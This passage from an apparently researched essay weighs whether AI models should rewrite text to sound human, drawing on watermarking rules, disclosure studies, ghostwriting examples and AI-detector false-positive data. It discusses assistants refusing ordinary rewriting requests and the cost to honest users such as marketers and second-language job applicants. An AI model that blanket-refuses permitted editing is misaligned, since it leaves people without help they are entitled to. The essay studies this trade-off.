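This worry differs from the complaint that detectors mistake second-language writing for machine text, because a watermark would correctly show that the applicant had used ChatGPT. But a recruiter might assume that AI invented a letter it only improved, since the mark looks the same in both cases. Letters from people who rely on AI for fluent English would carry the mark more often than letters from people who don't need the help.

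The Journal also reported a company survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. A company that protects a shared resource alone can lose customers to companies that don't, which is a good argument for a law that binds them all. Article 50 does this within the EU, so OpenAI's rivals can't lawfully attract customers there by leaving the marks out.

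The code also partly addresses the worry about stigma. Bontcheva and colleagues let signatories restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can be unreliable. Their examples include regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, but not recruiters. The list isn't complete, but if a provider kept to it, a university could check the essay by the student whose course bans AI, while an employer couldn't check the applicant's letter. That seems sensible, because only the student agreed to a rule against AI.

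Google adopted text watermarking earlier than OpenAI. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the SynthID watermark and tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. They did not find that users rated the marked answers worse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral are among the 103 organizations that the European Commission listed in November 2026 as signatories of the code's section for providers. By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to watermarking longer texts in the EU, but their signatures don't show how much of what ChatGPT and Claude write already carries a mark.

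None of these laws or commitments requires an assistant to refuse a request for more natural prose.

### Strict rules only in schools and exams

A provider could also apply strict output-based rules only in products that schools or examiners control. The provider of an exam platform, unlike that of a general assistant, knows that someone will mark the text and which rules apply. The platform could refuse all rewriting without affecting the applicant or the marketer, who would have no reason to use it.

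Chinese companies have done something similar for a few days at a time. Bloomberg reported that during the national university entrance exam in June 2025, Tencent and Moonshot turned off photo recognition in their chatbots so that candidates couldn't upload pictures of the questions to get answers. The restriction applied whether or not a user was taking the exam, so it inconvenienced people who wanted to identify a plant or read a menu, but only until the exams were over.

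Such a rule is firm only if students can't switch it off. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT, launched in July 2025, guides students with questions and hints instead of just giving them answers. It is useful to students who want to learn, but anyone who wants a finished essay can turn it off at any time. To enforce a rule, a school needs a version whose settings only staff can change.

Providers already write separate terms for education. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* limit teachers and other school staff to educational purposes and hold them to the general Usage Policy. But because these terms are for employees, they don't restrict a pupil who uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

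A school product shouldn't ban rewriting in every course, since some courses allow it. The teacher could choose a setting for each assignment, such as no help, comments only, or rewriting with a record of what the AI changed. If a detector wrongly flagged a student's essay, she could use the record to show her teacher how she wrote it. She may not want the teacher to read her rough drafts, though, so the school should say beforehand what the record contains and who can see it.

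## When undisclosed AI help misleads a reader

Supporters of the three positions disagree in part about how often sending a humanized text without mentioning AI misrepresents its authorship. An assistant should be wary of every request to humanize text if doing this nearly always deceives the reader, but a strict rule would prevent little deception if it seldom does.

### Statements, implications and silence

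The simplest way to mislead a reader about authorship is to lie, as when a student who used AI writes "I wrote this essay without AI" on the cover sheet.

A true statement can also mislead. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice imagined a teacher who writes a reference for a philosophy candidate and praises only his English and his attendance. The teacher never says the candidate is bad at philosophy, but readers will conclude that he is. Similarly, a student who spent the evening pasting in ChatGPT's paragraphs can truthfully say "I was up until two finishing this," which suggests that she wrote the work herself.

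In *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 undergraduates at US universities about using AI in academic writing. One student's teacher allowed AI as long as students attached their prompts. The student thought about 25 screenshots would look bad, so attached only the first few. Each screenshot was genuine, but together they gave the teacher a false idea of how much the AI had done.

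Silence is harder to judge, because writers leave out most of how a text was made and readers rarely mind. A novelist, for example, doesn't list the chapters an editor cut. Silence about authorship misleads only if the reader relies on authorship for some purpose and the convention in that setting is that the apparent author is the real one. American tort law has a comparable test for business deals. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), one side must correct the other's mistake about a basic fact if their relationship or "the customs of the trade" would lead the other side to expect to be told.

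A teacher marking an essay relies on authorship because she is judging the student's ability, and by convention a student's name on an essay means the student wrote it. The student whose course bans AI therefore misrepresents authorship by handing in the bicycle essay, even if she says nothing about who wrote it. A customer who reads the bicycle shop's newsletter to find out when the workshop is open does not rely on authorship, and the shop's name on the newsletter does not by convention mean that its staff wrote the text themselves.

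Humanizing a text goes further than not disclosing AI help, though, and can look like active concealment. In *Gordon v Selico* (1986), the English courts treated covering up dry rot in a flat before a sale as a misrepresentation, although nobody had said anything false about the walls. But people also paint walls because they like the colour, and painting is deceptive when it hides something the buyer is relying on. Similarly, removing a phrase like "stands as a testament to" from a paragraph is deceptive when it hides something the reader is relying on.

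### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

Undisclosed AI help would mislead few readers if they already suspected AI in everything they read. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) studied 647 people in the United States to test whether readers do. Each person read an e-mail from "Alex": a thank-you to a friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter for a data analyst's job or feedback on a marketing project. One group was told nothing about how the e-mail was written. The other groups were told that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had generated the whole message, or that it could be either. All participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

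Participants rated Alex 0.39 on a standardized scale when told Alex wrote without a chatbot and −0.94 when told Alex used one, a very large difference. Those told nothing about how Alex wrote rated Alex 0.43, statistically the same as for a human writer. In an article for the University of Michigan, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants and concludes that most people don't consider that a personal message might be AI-generated.

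The group that heard it could be either gave Alex 0.13. If people in doubt simply average the two impressions according to how likely they think each is, the probability they gave to AI was

(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

Zhu and Molnar consider this naive, since 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot for messages in the previous two weeks. That seems a little harsh, because participants had done so on only about two of those 14 days on average, and one message in five may not have been a bad guess. The ratings from the group that heard nothing are better evidence of naivety, because they imply a probability of about zero.

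Readers who aren't told about AI use therefore tend to give the sender full credit for the writing. But the comparison was with a message that Alex had generated entirely and left unchanged, so it doesn't show that readers would feel misled about a letter whose grammar AI had corrected. The data are also from late 2024, and as more people use AI for their own letters, they may come to expect it in other people's. Silence will then mislead fewer of them. Changing habits affect a written rule less, because a teacher who bans AI has told students she will assume they didn't use it.

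### What readers rely on in different settings

The table gives the usual conventions, though a particular teacher, journal or employer can set stricter ones.

| Setting | What the reader mainly relies on | Editing | Translation | Full drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed coursework | The student's skill and effort | Often allowed, but not under a complete ban | Depends on whether the course assesses language | Misleading unless the teacher allows it |
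| Journal article | Accuracy, and authors who answer for it | Some publishers don't require disclosure | Safest to disclose | Disclosure expected |
| Job application | True facts, and sometimes writing skill | Widely accepted | Accepted unless the job requires the language | Varies between employers |
| Marketing copy | Accurate claims | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, except for invented customers |
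| Speech | The speaker's commitment to the words | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Private letter | Sincerity and effort | Usually harmless | Usually harmless | Often resented |

Teachers accept some kinds of AI help with coursework and reject others. In *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025) described several cases to nine university teachers. All nine accepted a student who used ChatGPT to find the key points for an assignment and then wrote it in her own words, and two of them added that she needn't disclose this. All nine rejected a student who had ChatGPT write his essays for a course that banned it and then paraphrased them so that they wouldn't seem AI-generated. One teacher compared this with paraphrasing somebody's old essay. The second student broke a ban, used ChatGPT for the full draft and hid that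 he had, so the answers don't show how much each of these mattered.

Course rules are often vague about the cases in between. Kim and colleagues interviewed a student whose syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. The student took this as permission to paste in text the AI had written, though the teacher probably meant something narrower. A student who misreads a rule like this can mislead the teacher without intending to.

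Journals have clearer rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to disclose on submission whether and how they used AI. It doesn't accept a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy of the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, took the same position in 2023. Some publishers make an exception for light editing. Springer Nature, for example, has not required authors to declare AI copy-editing that only improves the readability, grammar and tone of text they wrote themselves. A researcher who writes in a second language can therefore have AI polish a paper without declaring it at some journals, but others may require disclosure.

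Employers' rules differ more. The British civil service tells applicants that AI can be useful, but that their examples must be true and come from their own experience. Under that rule, the second-language applicant could send a thoroughly rewritten letter once the invented detail about brake cables was removed. In early 2025, Anthropic asked its own job applicants not to use AI assistants when applying. By July, it let them refine their applications with Claude after writing a first draft themselves. Because of that change, an applicant who refined a draft this way without disclosing it would have misled Anthropic's recruiters in March but would have been following the rules in August.

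Readers of advertisements want to know whether the claims are true, and few suppose that the shop's owner wrote the copy. But authorship matters when the writing relies on a particular person's experience. Since October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission has banned reviews and testimonials from customers who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, so the bicycle shop can't publish a letter from a grateful customer it made up.

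Private letters have hardly any written rules, but readers may mind AI use most there. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) showed 261 people in Japan several texts written entirely by AI, then told them that AI had generated or edited some percentage of each, from 0 to 100. The higher the stated percentage, the more their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell. Trust fell more for letters to friends, such as thanks or encouragement to someone in hospital, than for factual texts like encyclopedia entries. One participant gave the writer of an apology lower ratings after being told that AI had contributed only 10%.

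The kind of help still matters in a personal letter. A person who has AI translate an apology still has to decide what to say. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher, in which readers found an apology less sincere if the writer had used AI, but the drop was smaller if the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar.

Readers can resent the use of AI even when it doesn't deceive them. In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent students a message of support after the shooting at Michigan State University. A line at the end credited ChatGPT, so the message didn't mislead anyone about who wrote it. Students were still upset, because the occasion called for a person to make the effort of writing it, and the college apologized.

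### Ghostwriting

A ghostwriter may write every word. If having someone else draft a whole text were deceptive in itself, all ghostwriting would be deceptive.

Peggy Noonan wrote the speech Ronald Reagan gave after the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, and people who learn this don't usually feel cheated. Listeners know that presidents have speechwriters. They rely on the president to mean what he says and take responsibility for it, which he can do even if someone else wrote the speech.

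In medical journals, undisclosed ghostwriting is a scandal. Court documents released in 2009 showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a firm to draft articles on hormone therapy, which academics then published under their own names. Doctors thought they were reading an independent expert's view of the evidence. ICMJE's rules allow professional writers, but authors have to acknowledge their help.

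In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Christian courts Roxane with love letters that Cyrano wrote, and she falls in love with their author. Christian never claims to have written them, but they still mislead Roxane because she is using them to find out what he is like.

Whether a text misleads depends more on whether readers know that such help is normal, and whether they are using the text to judge the person who signed it, than on the amount of help. A speech can be written entirely by someone else and deceive nobody, while a few borrowed lines in a love letter might deceive the person who receives it.

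Replacing a human ghostwriter with an AI changes less than one might expect. A senator who delivers a speech written by ChatGPT still has to stand behind it, and the audience had no reason to think the senator wrote it alone. Some listeners may feel that a human speechwriter would at least have cared about the subject, and if that feeling becomes common, the convention of accepting undisclosed ghostwriting may change. That convention lets senators leave the help unmentioned, but a senator who tells an interviewer "I wrote every word myself" is lying, whether the ghostwriter was a human or an AI.

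### Why people keep quiet

Adnin and colleagues surveyed 97 college students in mid-2024, and interviewed 15 who had not always disclosed their AI use. Only nine of the 97 always disclosed it. The other 88 gave overlapping reasons for keeping quiet:

- 54% thought others would judge them
- 44% expected a penalty
- 39% wanted an advantage over other students
- 37% felt that it was cheating

Fear of being judged was therefore a more common reason than guilt. Fifty-two of the 97 students said their courses allowed AI, so at least 43 students with permission sometimes didn't disclose using it, though some of them may not have been required to. The students came from mailing lists, Slack channels and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for students in general.

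In the survey, 61% said they often or always changed AI text considerably so that it wouldn't seem AI-generated, slightly more than the 56% who did so to improve it. One interviewee took less trouble to hide AI use in printed assignments than in online ones, because she thought a teacher was less likely to catch it in print. Another referenced ChatGPT in a course that permitted it, but hid its use where the policy was unclear.

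Many students don't think they have anything to confess. Of the 88, 69% said that keeping quiet harmed nobody, and 66% compared AI to tools like Grammarly. Six of the nine teachers also thought AI was similar to grammar checkers or search engines, so the comparison is not just an excuse. But a grammar checker doesn't write the essay, and all nine teachers disapproved of the student who had ChatGPT write one.

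Kim and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning more closely, using chat logs as well as interviews, and sorted the students' justifications into 23 types. The most common was that the assignment was only busywork. Some students argued that copying from AI wasn't plagiarism because no human author had lost anything, or because the AI had combined many sources instead of copying one. These arguments have some force if plagiarism means stealing another writer's work, but they overlook the teacher, who relies on the essay to find out what the student can do and is misled even if nothing was stolen.

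Students also justified using AI text by saying it sounded like them. One had spent a long time training ChatGPT to imitate her style and was confident in the results. In such cases, humanizing the text changes how both the user and the reader see it. A student who reads a fluent paragraph in her own voice may sincerely come to think of it as hers, though she would struggle to explain it to her teacher.

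Fifteen of the 20 students moved between these justifications during the interview, sometimes contradicting themselves. Some argued that paraphrasing made the work their own, but still ran it through a detector before handing it in. One student who used AI against a teacher's wishes said, "I'm lying to them now, and that's wrong". Kim and colleagues recruited only students who used AI for writing at least sometimes, so the study can't show how common such views are.

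### Does the penalty for honesty excuse concealment?

The students who expect others to judge them are probably right. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, two business professors, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three examples in which trust fell by 16–20%.

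Schilke and Reimann then looked for the reasons in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. This half trusted him less, by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They also found his way of working less typical, and thought him less committed to the job and less authentic. Their further experiment gave similar results.

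Other teams have also found a penalty, but its size varies. It was 1.69 standard deviations when Zhu and Molnar's participants judged the sender of an entirely AI-generated message. For creative writing it was only 0.24, according to *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary of 16 experiments with 27,491 people. The paper it summarizes, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), describes the effect as hard to remove, since several methods that seemed promising in earlier research failed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small study of news readers, found that some disclosures did not lower trust.

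The variation may come partly from differences in what people were judging. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which learning that AI was used did not change readers' trust in the text's quality but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working. That would explain why the penalty is so large in letters, where readers mainly want to know about the writer.

One could argue that this penalty excuses concealment. If two applicants use AI to write equally good letters and only one admits it, the honest one is worse off. The readers who impose the penalty may also be hypocrites. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann observe that people criticize others for using AI while using it themselves. They also warn in their 2026 paper that an unenforced duty to disclose mainly burdens those who comply.

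The reply is that the penalty shows readers care. If learning about the AI use would change what a reader thinks of the writer, withholding it leaves the reader with an opinion they wouldn't otherwise hold. Someone who hides AI use because the reader would mind can hardly say it makes no difference to the reader.

This reply works for the teacher and the friend, but it doesn't apply everywhere, because people care about many things they have no claim to know. An employer might think less of an applicant who is pregnant, or whose sister checked the letter for mistakes, and the applicant needn't mention either. If the job involves no writing and the employer has no rule about AI, a recruiter who marks down a second-language applicant for getting help with English is penalizing something irrelevant to the job. The applicant may reasonably say nothing, but may not lie if the recruiter asks.

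In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann report that trust seems to fall further if somebody else exposes the AI use than if the writer admits it. This gives people a selfish reason to be open, but only if they think someone is likely to find out. Teachers can do more to encourage openness by saying in advance that students won't lose marks for disclosing permitted AI use. The student with the 25 screenshots didn't believe it was safe to be honest, even though the teacher allowed AI.

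### One rule for every request

Outside jokes and fiction, a ban on false statements about authorship makes sense in nearly every setting. A ban that also covers undisclosed AI help makes sense for assessed coursework, journals that require disclosure, and job applications when the employer restricts AI or is testing how the applicant writes. It makes little sense for speeches and ordinary marketing copy, because readers don't expect the named person or company to have written them.

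Private letters fall in between. A friend who gets a generated apology may well be misled about how much thought went into it, but the friend and the sender are better placed than a software company to decide what they owe each other. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that people judge the need for disclosure by the reader's purpose, the formality of the occasion and how much the AI did. A general rule could hardly account for all three.

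These differences suggest that an assistant can't judge from the text alone whether humanized prose is deceptive. It is deceptive in an essay for a course that bans AI, but not in the bicycle shop's newsletter. Anthropic's clause on "proper permission or attribution" fits these cases better than a general ban on presenting AI text as human, because whether the clause applies depends on what the recipient allows.

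## Who asks for rewriting and what a refusal costs them

The harm from refusing to humanize text depends on how many honest users ask for it and how easily they could manage without it.

### What usage data can and can't show

Editing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT. Between May 2024 and June 2025, about 28% of messages on its individual plans concerned writing. The largest group of these, 10.6% of all messages, were requests to edit or critique text the user had supplied. By mid-2025 people were sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, which suggests more than 250 million such requests daily. If one in a hundred of those were for more human-sounding prose, that would be over 2.5 million a day.

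Writing's share of messages fell from 36% to 24% in the year to July 2025. But total messages grew more than fivefold, so people were sending over three times as many messages about writing. Writing is still among the top three uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which puts the number of users at more than a billion. It comes up more often at work than outside it, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Those figures leave out accounts that organizations manage, so they probably miss many marketers.

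These figures don't show why people want their text edited. An automated classifier assigned each message to a topic, using the message and up to ten earlier ones in the chat. The editing category covers newsletters, apologies and dishonest essays alike, and doesn't record whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The 2024–25 sample also excludes deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18, so it misses many school pupils and perhaps some people who deleted their chats to hide them.

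In April 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of students' conversations with Claude, drawn from accounts with university e-mail addresses. It covered 574,740 conversations over 18 days, according to The Hechinger Report. In nearly half of them, the student sought an answer or finished content with little back-and-forth. The blog post *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025) quotes some examples that worried Anthropic, including requests to "rewrite marketing and business texts to avoid plagiarism detection".

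Students who make such requests may want to hide text copied from a website rather than AI use, since plagiarism checkers look for passages that match existing sources. The Decoder describes the texts as assignments, which is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say so. The accounts of the analysis also don't include a count of these requests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether students who wanted answers to multiple-choice questions were taking an exam or practising for one. Computer science students, who probably write fewer essays than most, made up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of American students.

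The share of people who ask for humanized text to deceive someone is therefore unknown, and usage data give no good reason to change the 300 in 1,000 assumed in the earlier calculations.

### What language help does for second-language writers

Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in eight countries for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). Early in their careers, scientists from countries with moderate English proficiency reported taking about 50% longer than native speakers to write a paper in English. Non-native speakers were also about two and a half times as likely to report having a paper rejected because of its English. These are the scientists' own estimates, and some may have blamed their English for a rejection that had other causes.

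AI can offset some of this disadvantage. The Hechinger Report describes a 2023 experiment in which 117 Chinese students wrote an essay in English and then revised it with ChatGPT, a human writing coach, checklists or no help. Those with ChatGPT improved their essays the most, but they learned no more about the topic than the others. That is a serious drawback for a student, but it matters much less to a job applicant, who already knows what happened at the bicycle workshop and only needs to describe it well.

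*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found a similar benefit outside the laboratory. It studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the grammar, style and clarity of the essays improved sharply, and by 2025 the gain was roughly twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. The substance of the essays improved less.

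However, the programme forbade this help, and applicants signed a statement that they had not used it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, still classed at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants in 2025. Many of these applicants may well have needed help with their English, but they also broke their promise not to use AI.

The help didn't clearly improve their chances either. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's estimated chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points compared with otherwise similar applicants. The typical AI user submitted two or three such essays. Isley and colleagues adjusted for nearly 400 characteristics, but there may be differences they couldn't measure.

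Cheap AI help does not automatically make competition fairer. KQED reports that the writing of high-income international students with college-educated parents improved markedly, while lower-income students whose parents had not attended college gained less. One likely reason is that the poorer students used ChatGPT less, or less effectively.

Human editing provides a benchmark for how much language help usually changes a text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after human editing by Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. Wordvice tells its editors to correct grammar, clarity, word choice and "naturalness" while preserving the writer's meaning. In the median document, the editors added and deleted text equal to 17.5% of the original's length. More than a third of the documents came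 from the company's admissions essay service, so applicants were paying people to make their English sound natural before they could ask an AI assistant to do it.

The bicycle rewrite goes much further than that. An editor who changed a client's letter so much would be writing a new one.

There is less evidence on where second-language writers think polishing ends and replacement begins. *Generative AI use in college writing classes*, an analysis of students' chat logs and papers, found that students of English as a foreign language put less AI-generated text into their papers than their classmates did. They may have wanted help with their own sentences rather than replacements, or they may have used AI for different tasks. The job applicant can test each sentence by asking whether they could discuss it in an interview. They could discuss "I can now true a wheel" if it is true, but a question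 about the invented shed would be awkward.

### How the evidence on false accusations has changed

The best-known evidence that detectors treat second-language writers unfairly comes from an early 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and ZeroGPT, on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them.

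On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

Liang and colleagues thought the cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which makes their text more predictable, and many detectors treated predictable text as a sign of AI. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Among paper abstracts from a 2023 machine-learning conference, those by authors working in countries where English isn't the native language also had lower perplexity than the others.

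To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average share flagged as AI-generated fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The researchers noted the paradox that second-language writers might need AI to avoid accusations of using it.

The study was small, as the researchers acknowledged, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and task, so language may not explain the whole gap between them. The vocabulary experiment partly addresses this objection because it changed the wording of the same essays.

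Tests of newer commercial detectors have mostly not found the same problem. Isley and colleagues tested two of them on essays that applicants to a competitive master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT was in general use. GPTZero wrongly classed 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays as AI-written with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram no more than 0.1%. International applicants and those who had taken a language test were no more likely to get a false positive. GPTZero was one of the seven detectors in the 2023 study, so it has probably improved a lot, although these applicants may also write better English than people practising for TOEFL.

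Other results are similar. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 research abstracts. Carefully developed detectors aren't necessarily biased against non-native writers, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026). *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, whose software many universities use, responded to the 2023 study with its own finding that its detector had a significant gap only for texts of under 300 words. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

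Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them on the unedited documents from 2018 to 2022, and the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four that relied on simple measures of predictability flagged almost everything. These extremes are partly due to the test using the same cutoff for every detector, but they show how easily someone who downloads a detector and picks an untested cutoff could accuse almost everyone of using AI. The test included no native speakers, so it can't show whether detectors are biased against second-language writers.

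Professional editing by humans cut the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from about 17% to 8%, but raised that of another, LastDE+, from about 20% to 27%. A student who pays an editor therefore can't know whether the corrections will make a detector more or less likely to flag her work as AI-written.

Even a good detector can produce more false accusations if a school misreads its output. Pangram, for example, has a separate label for text that mixes human and AI writing. When Isley and colleagues counted that label as AI too, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of the essays from before ChatGPT. Because each applicant submitted several essays, 6% to 12% of applicants had at least one essay flagged.

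### How many flags are wrong in 1,000 essays

A teacher who sees a flag needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which depends on both the detector and how many students used AI. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and the detector catches 80 of those. One AI essay in ten is plausible for some universities. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* reports that 9.8% of work in the UK and 19.4% in the US exceeded Turnitin's threshold of 80% AI text.

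| False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1 | about 1% |
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |

The lower rate is close to what Isley and colleagues found for good commercial detectors. The higher rate is the average for the American essays in the 2023 study, which Liang and colleagues described as near-perfect accuracy. Yet at that rate, more than a third of the accused students are innocent.

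False accusations make up a larger share of flags where cheating is rare. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would catch 16 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 49 honest students, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. At a rate of 0.1%, about 6% would be wrong.

A student's risk of being falsely flagged also grows over a degree. At a 5% false positive rate, a student who hands in ten essays would have a 40% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. A few students whose style triggers false positives may be flagged repeatedly, while most never are.

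### Why an innocent writer might ask for a rewrite

With the best detectors, few people who ask for a rewrite will have had their own writing wrongly flagged as AI. Many more may fear it, since students often don't know which detector a teacher uses or how the teacher interprets its results. One example is Miles Pulvers, the Boston student who checks every essay before handing it in.

A false positive is also hard to dispute because an AI-text detector usually gives only a label or a score. A plagiarism checker identifies the matching source, so a student can show that the match is a coincidence or a proper quotation. When a detector flags her essay, she has no such evidence to rebut, and changing the text until the score falls may seem like the only remedy.

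Asking an assistant to make a text sound more human can make detectors more likely to flag it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, and neither detector flagged any of them. They then had one of Google's Gemini models improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the new versions and GPTZero 38%. The detectors were right that an AI had worked on the text, but people had written all the originals. These were also published abstracts, not student essays. In 2023, by contrast, detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT enriched them.

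A rewrite also weakens the evidence in the student's favour. Under the University of Southern California's guidance for instructors, *Academic Integrity & Generative AI*, a detector's result alone isn't enough to find a student responsible. Instructors should look for other signs, such as a change of voice from earlier assignments or a lack of drafts, and can ask how the student wrote the essay.

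The flagged student would do well on all of these with her original essay. It sounds like her other work, her notes lead up to it, and she can explain why each paragraph is there. After an AI rewrite, the essay would sound like somebody else, she would have no drafts of the new sentences, and she could no longer truthfully tell her teacher that she hadn't used AI.

A refusal therefore does the accused student little harm if the assistant helps her defend the original, and it may protect her from a mistake. A student who hasn't been accused and only wants a lower detector score can still revise the essay herself. That takes time and can make the writing worse, as it did for Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter who now leaves out commas.

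### Wanting to sound like oneself

Some people ask for a rewrite because a text that is supposed to represent them sounds like everybody else's. A marketer might paste in three old newsletters and ask the assistant to copy their sentence length, vocabulary and jokes. An applicant might supply an e-mail they wrote without help as a sample of their style. Someone else might only want to remove stock phrases like "fosters a deep sense of connection".

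Second-language writers have some reason to worry that AI help with fluent English can make their voice less distinctive. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some of them with AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'.

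AI doesn't always make writing more alike. In another randomized experiment, students with access to AI wrote essays no more similar to one another than those of students without it, although detectors flagged more of the text from students with access. But Baumler and colleagues found that people who edit an AI draft by hand don't fully remove the model's style, so it makes sense to ask the model for help.

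Writers who have never used AI may also want to remove phrases associated with it, because human readers make false accusations too. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. The more an officer suspected AI, the lower they rated the essay, even after the study adjusted for the essay's quality. Once the study also accounted for suspicion, GPTZero's classification made no clear difference to the rating. In about a third of the cases where an officer leaned towards AI, GPTZero had classed the essay as human. Five officers at one university are a small sample, but the result suggests that sounding like AI lowers writers' ratings whether or not they used it.

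Someone who asks an assistant to match their personal style may still intend to deceive. A student whose course bans AI, for example, benefits from an essay in her own voice because her teacher may compare it with her earlier work.

### Would grammar help or feedback be enough?

Critics of humanizing can reply that an assistant could help honest users without rewriting anything. It could correct their grammar, or comment on the draft and let them make the changes. If that served them equally well, they would lose almost nothing if the assistant refused to humanize their text.

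Grammar help is useless for the bicycle paragraph, which has no mistakes but could be about anybody. Feedback is more promising, since an assistant could point out that "a truly transformative experience" is empty and ask what happened at the workshop. Whether feedback is enough depends on who is asking.

Refusing to rewrite works best for the student whose essay was flagged as AI-written. She can already write the essay herself, and she has good reason to keep AI text out of it. If her course allows feedback, the assistant can mark phrases that sound formulaic for her to replace. Otherwise, she can keep the essay as it is and defend it.

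A student whose course bans AI loses nothing she was entitled to when an assistant refuses to rewrite her text. The alternative that critics propose may already give her more help than the course allows.

The reply doesn't give the marketer what they need. They could rework the newsletter by hand from the assistant's comments, but they would spend half an hour a week protecting readers who don't care who wrote it. They also want the assistant to give the newsletter the shop's usual voice, and correcting the grammar won't do that.

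Feedback is better than rewriting if the employer is testing how well applicants write English, but for a job repairing bicycles, it leaves the applicant to do the part they find hardest. If a letter takes a native speaker two hours, and the extra time Amano and colleagues found for scientific papers applies to letters too, the applicant would need three hours for each letter, or ten extra hours for ten applications. An assistant could save most of that time without inventing anything by asking for two or three real details and then rewriting the letter.

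## Whether refusing prevents misrepresentation

Refusing to humanize AI text denies help to honest users, so a refusal is worthwhile only if it prevents enough deception to outweigh that harm. Whether it does depends largely on how easily people can get the rewrite elsewhere and whether their readers would have recognized the original as AI text.

### When a refusal does more good than harm

The trade-off for Anthropic's 1,000 senders applies to any one kind of request. Refusing everybody does more good than harm when

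*p* × *s* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

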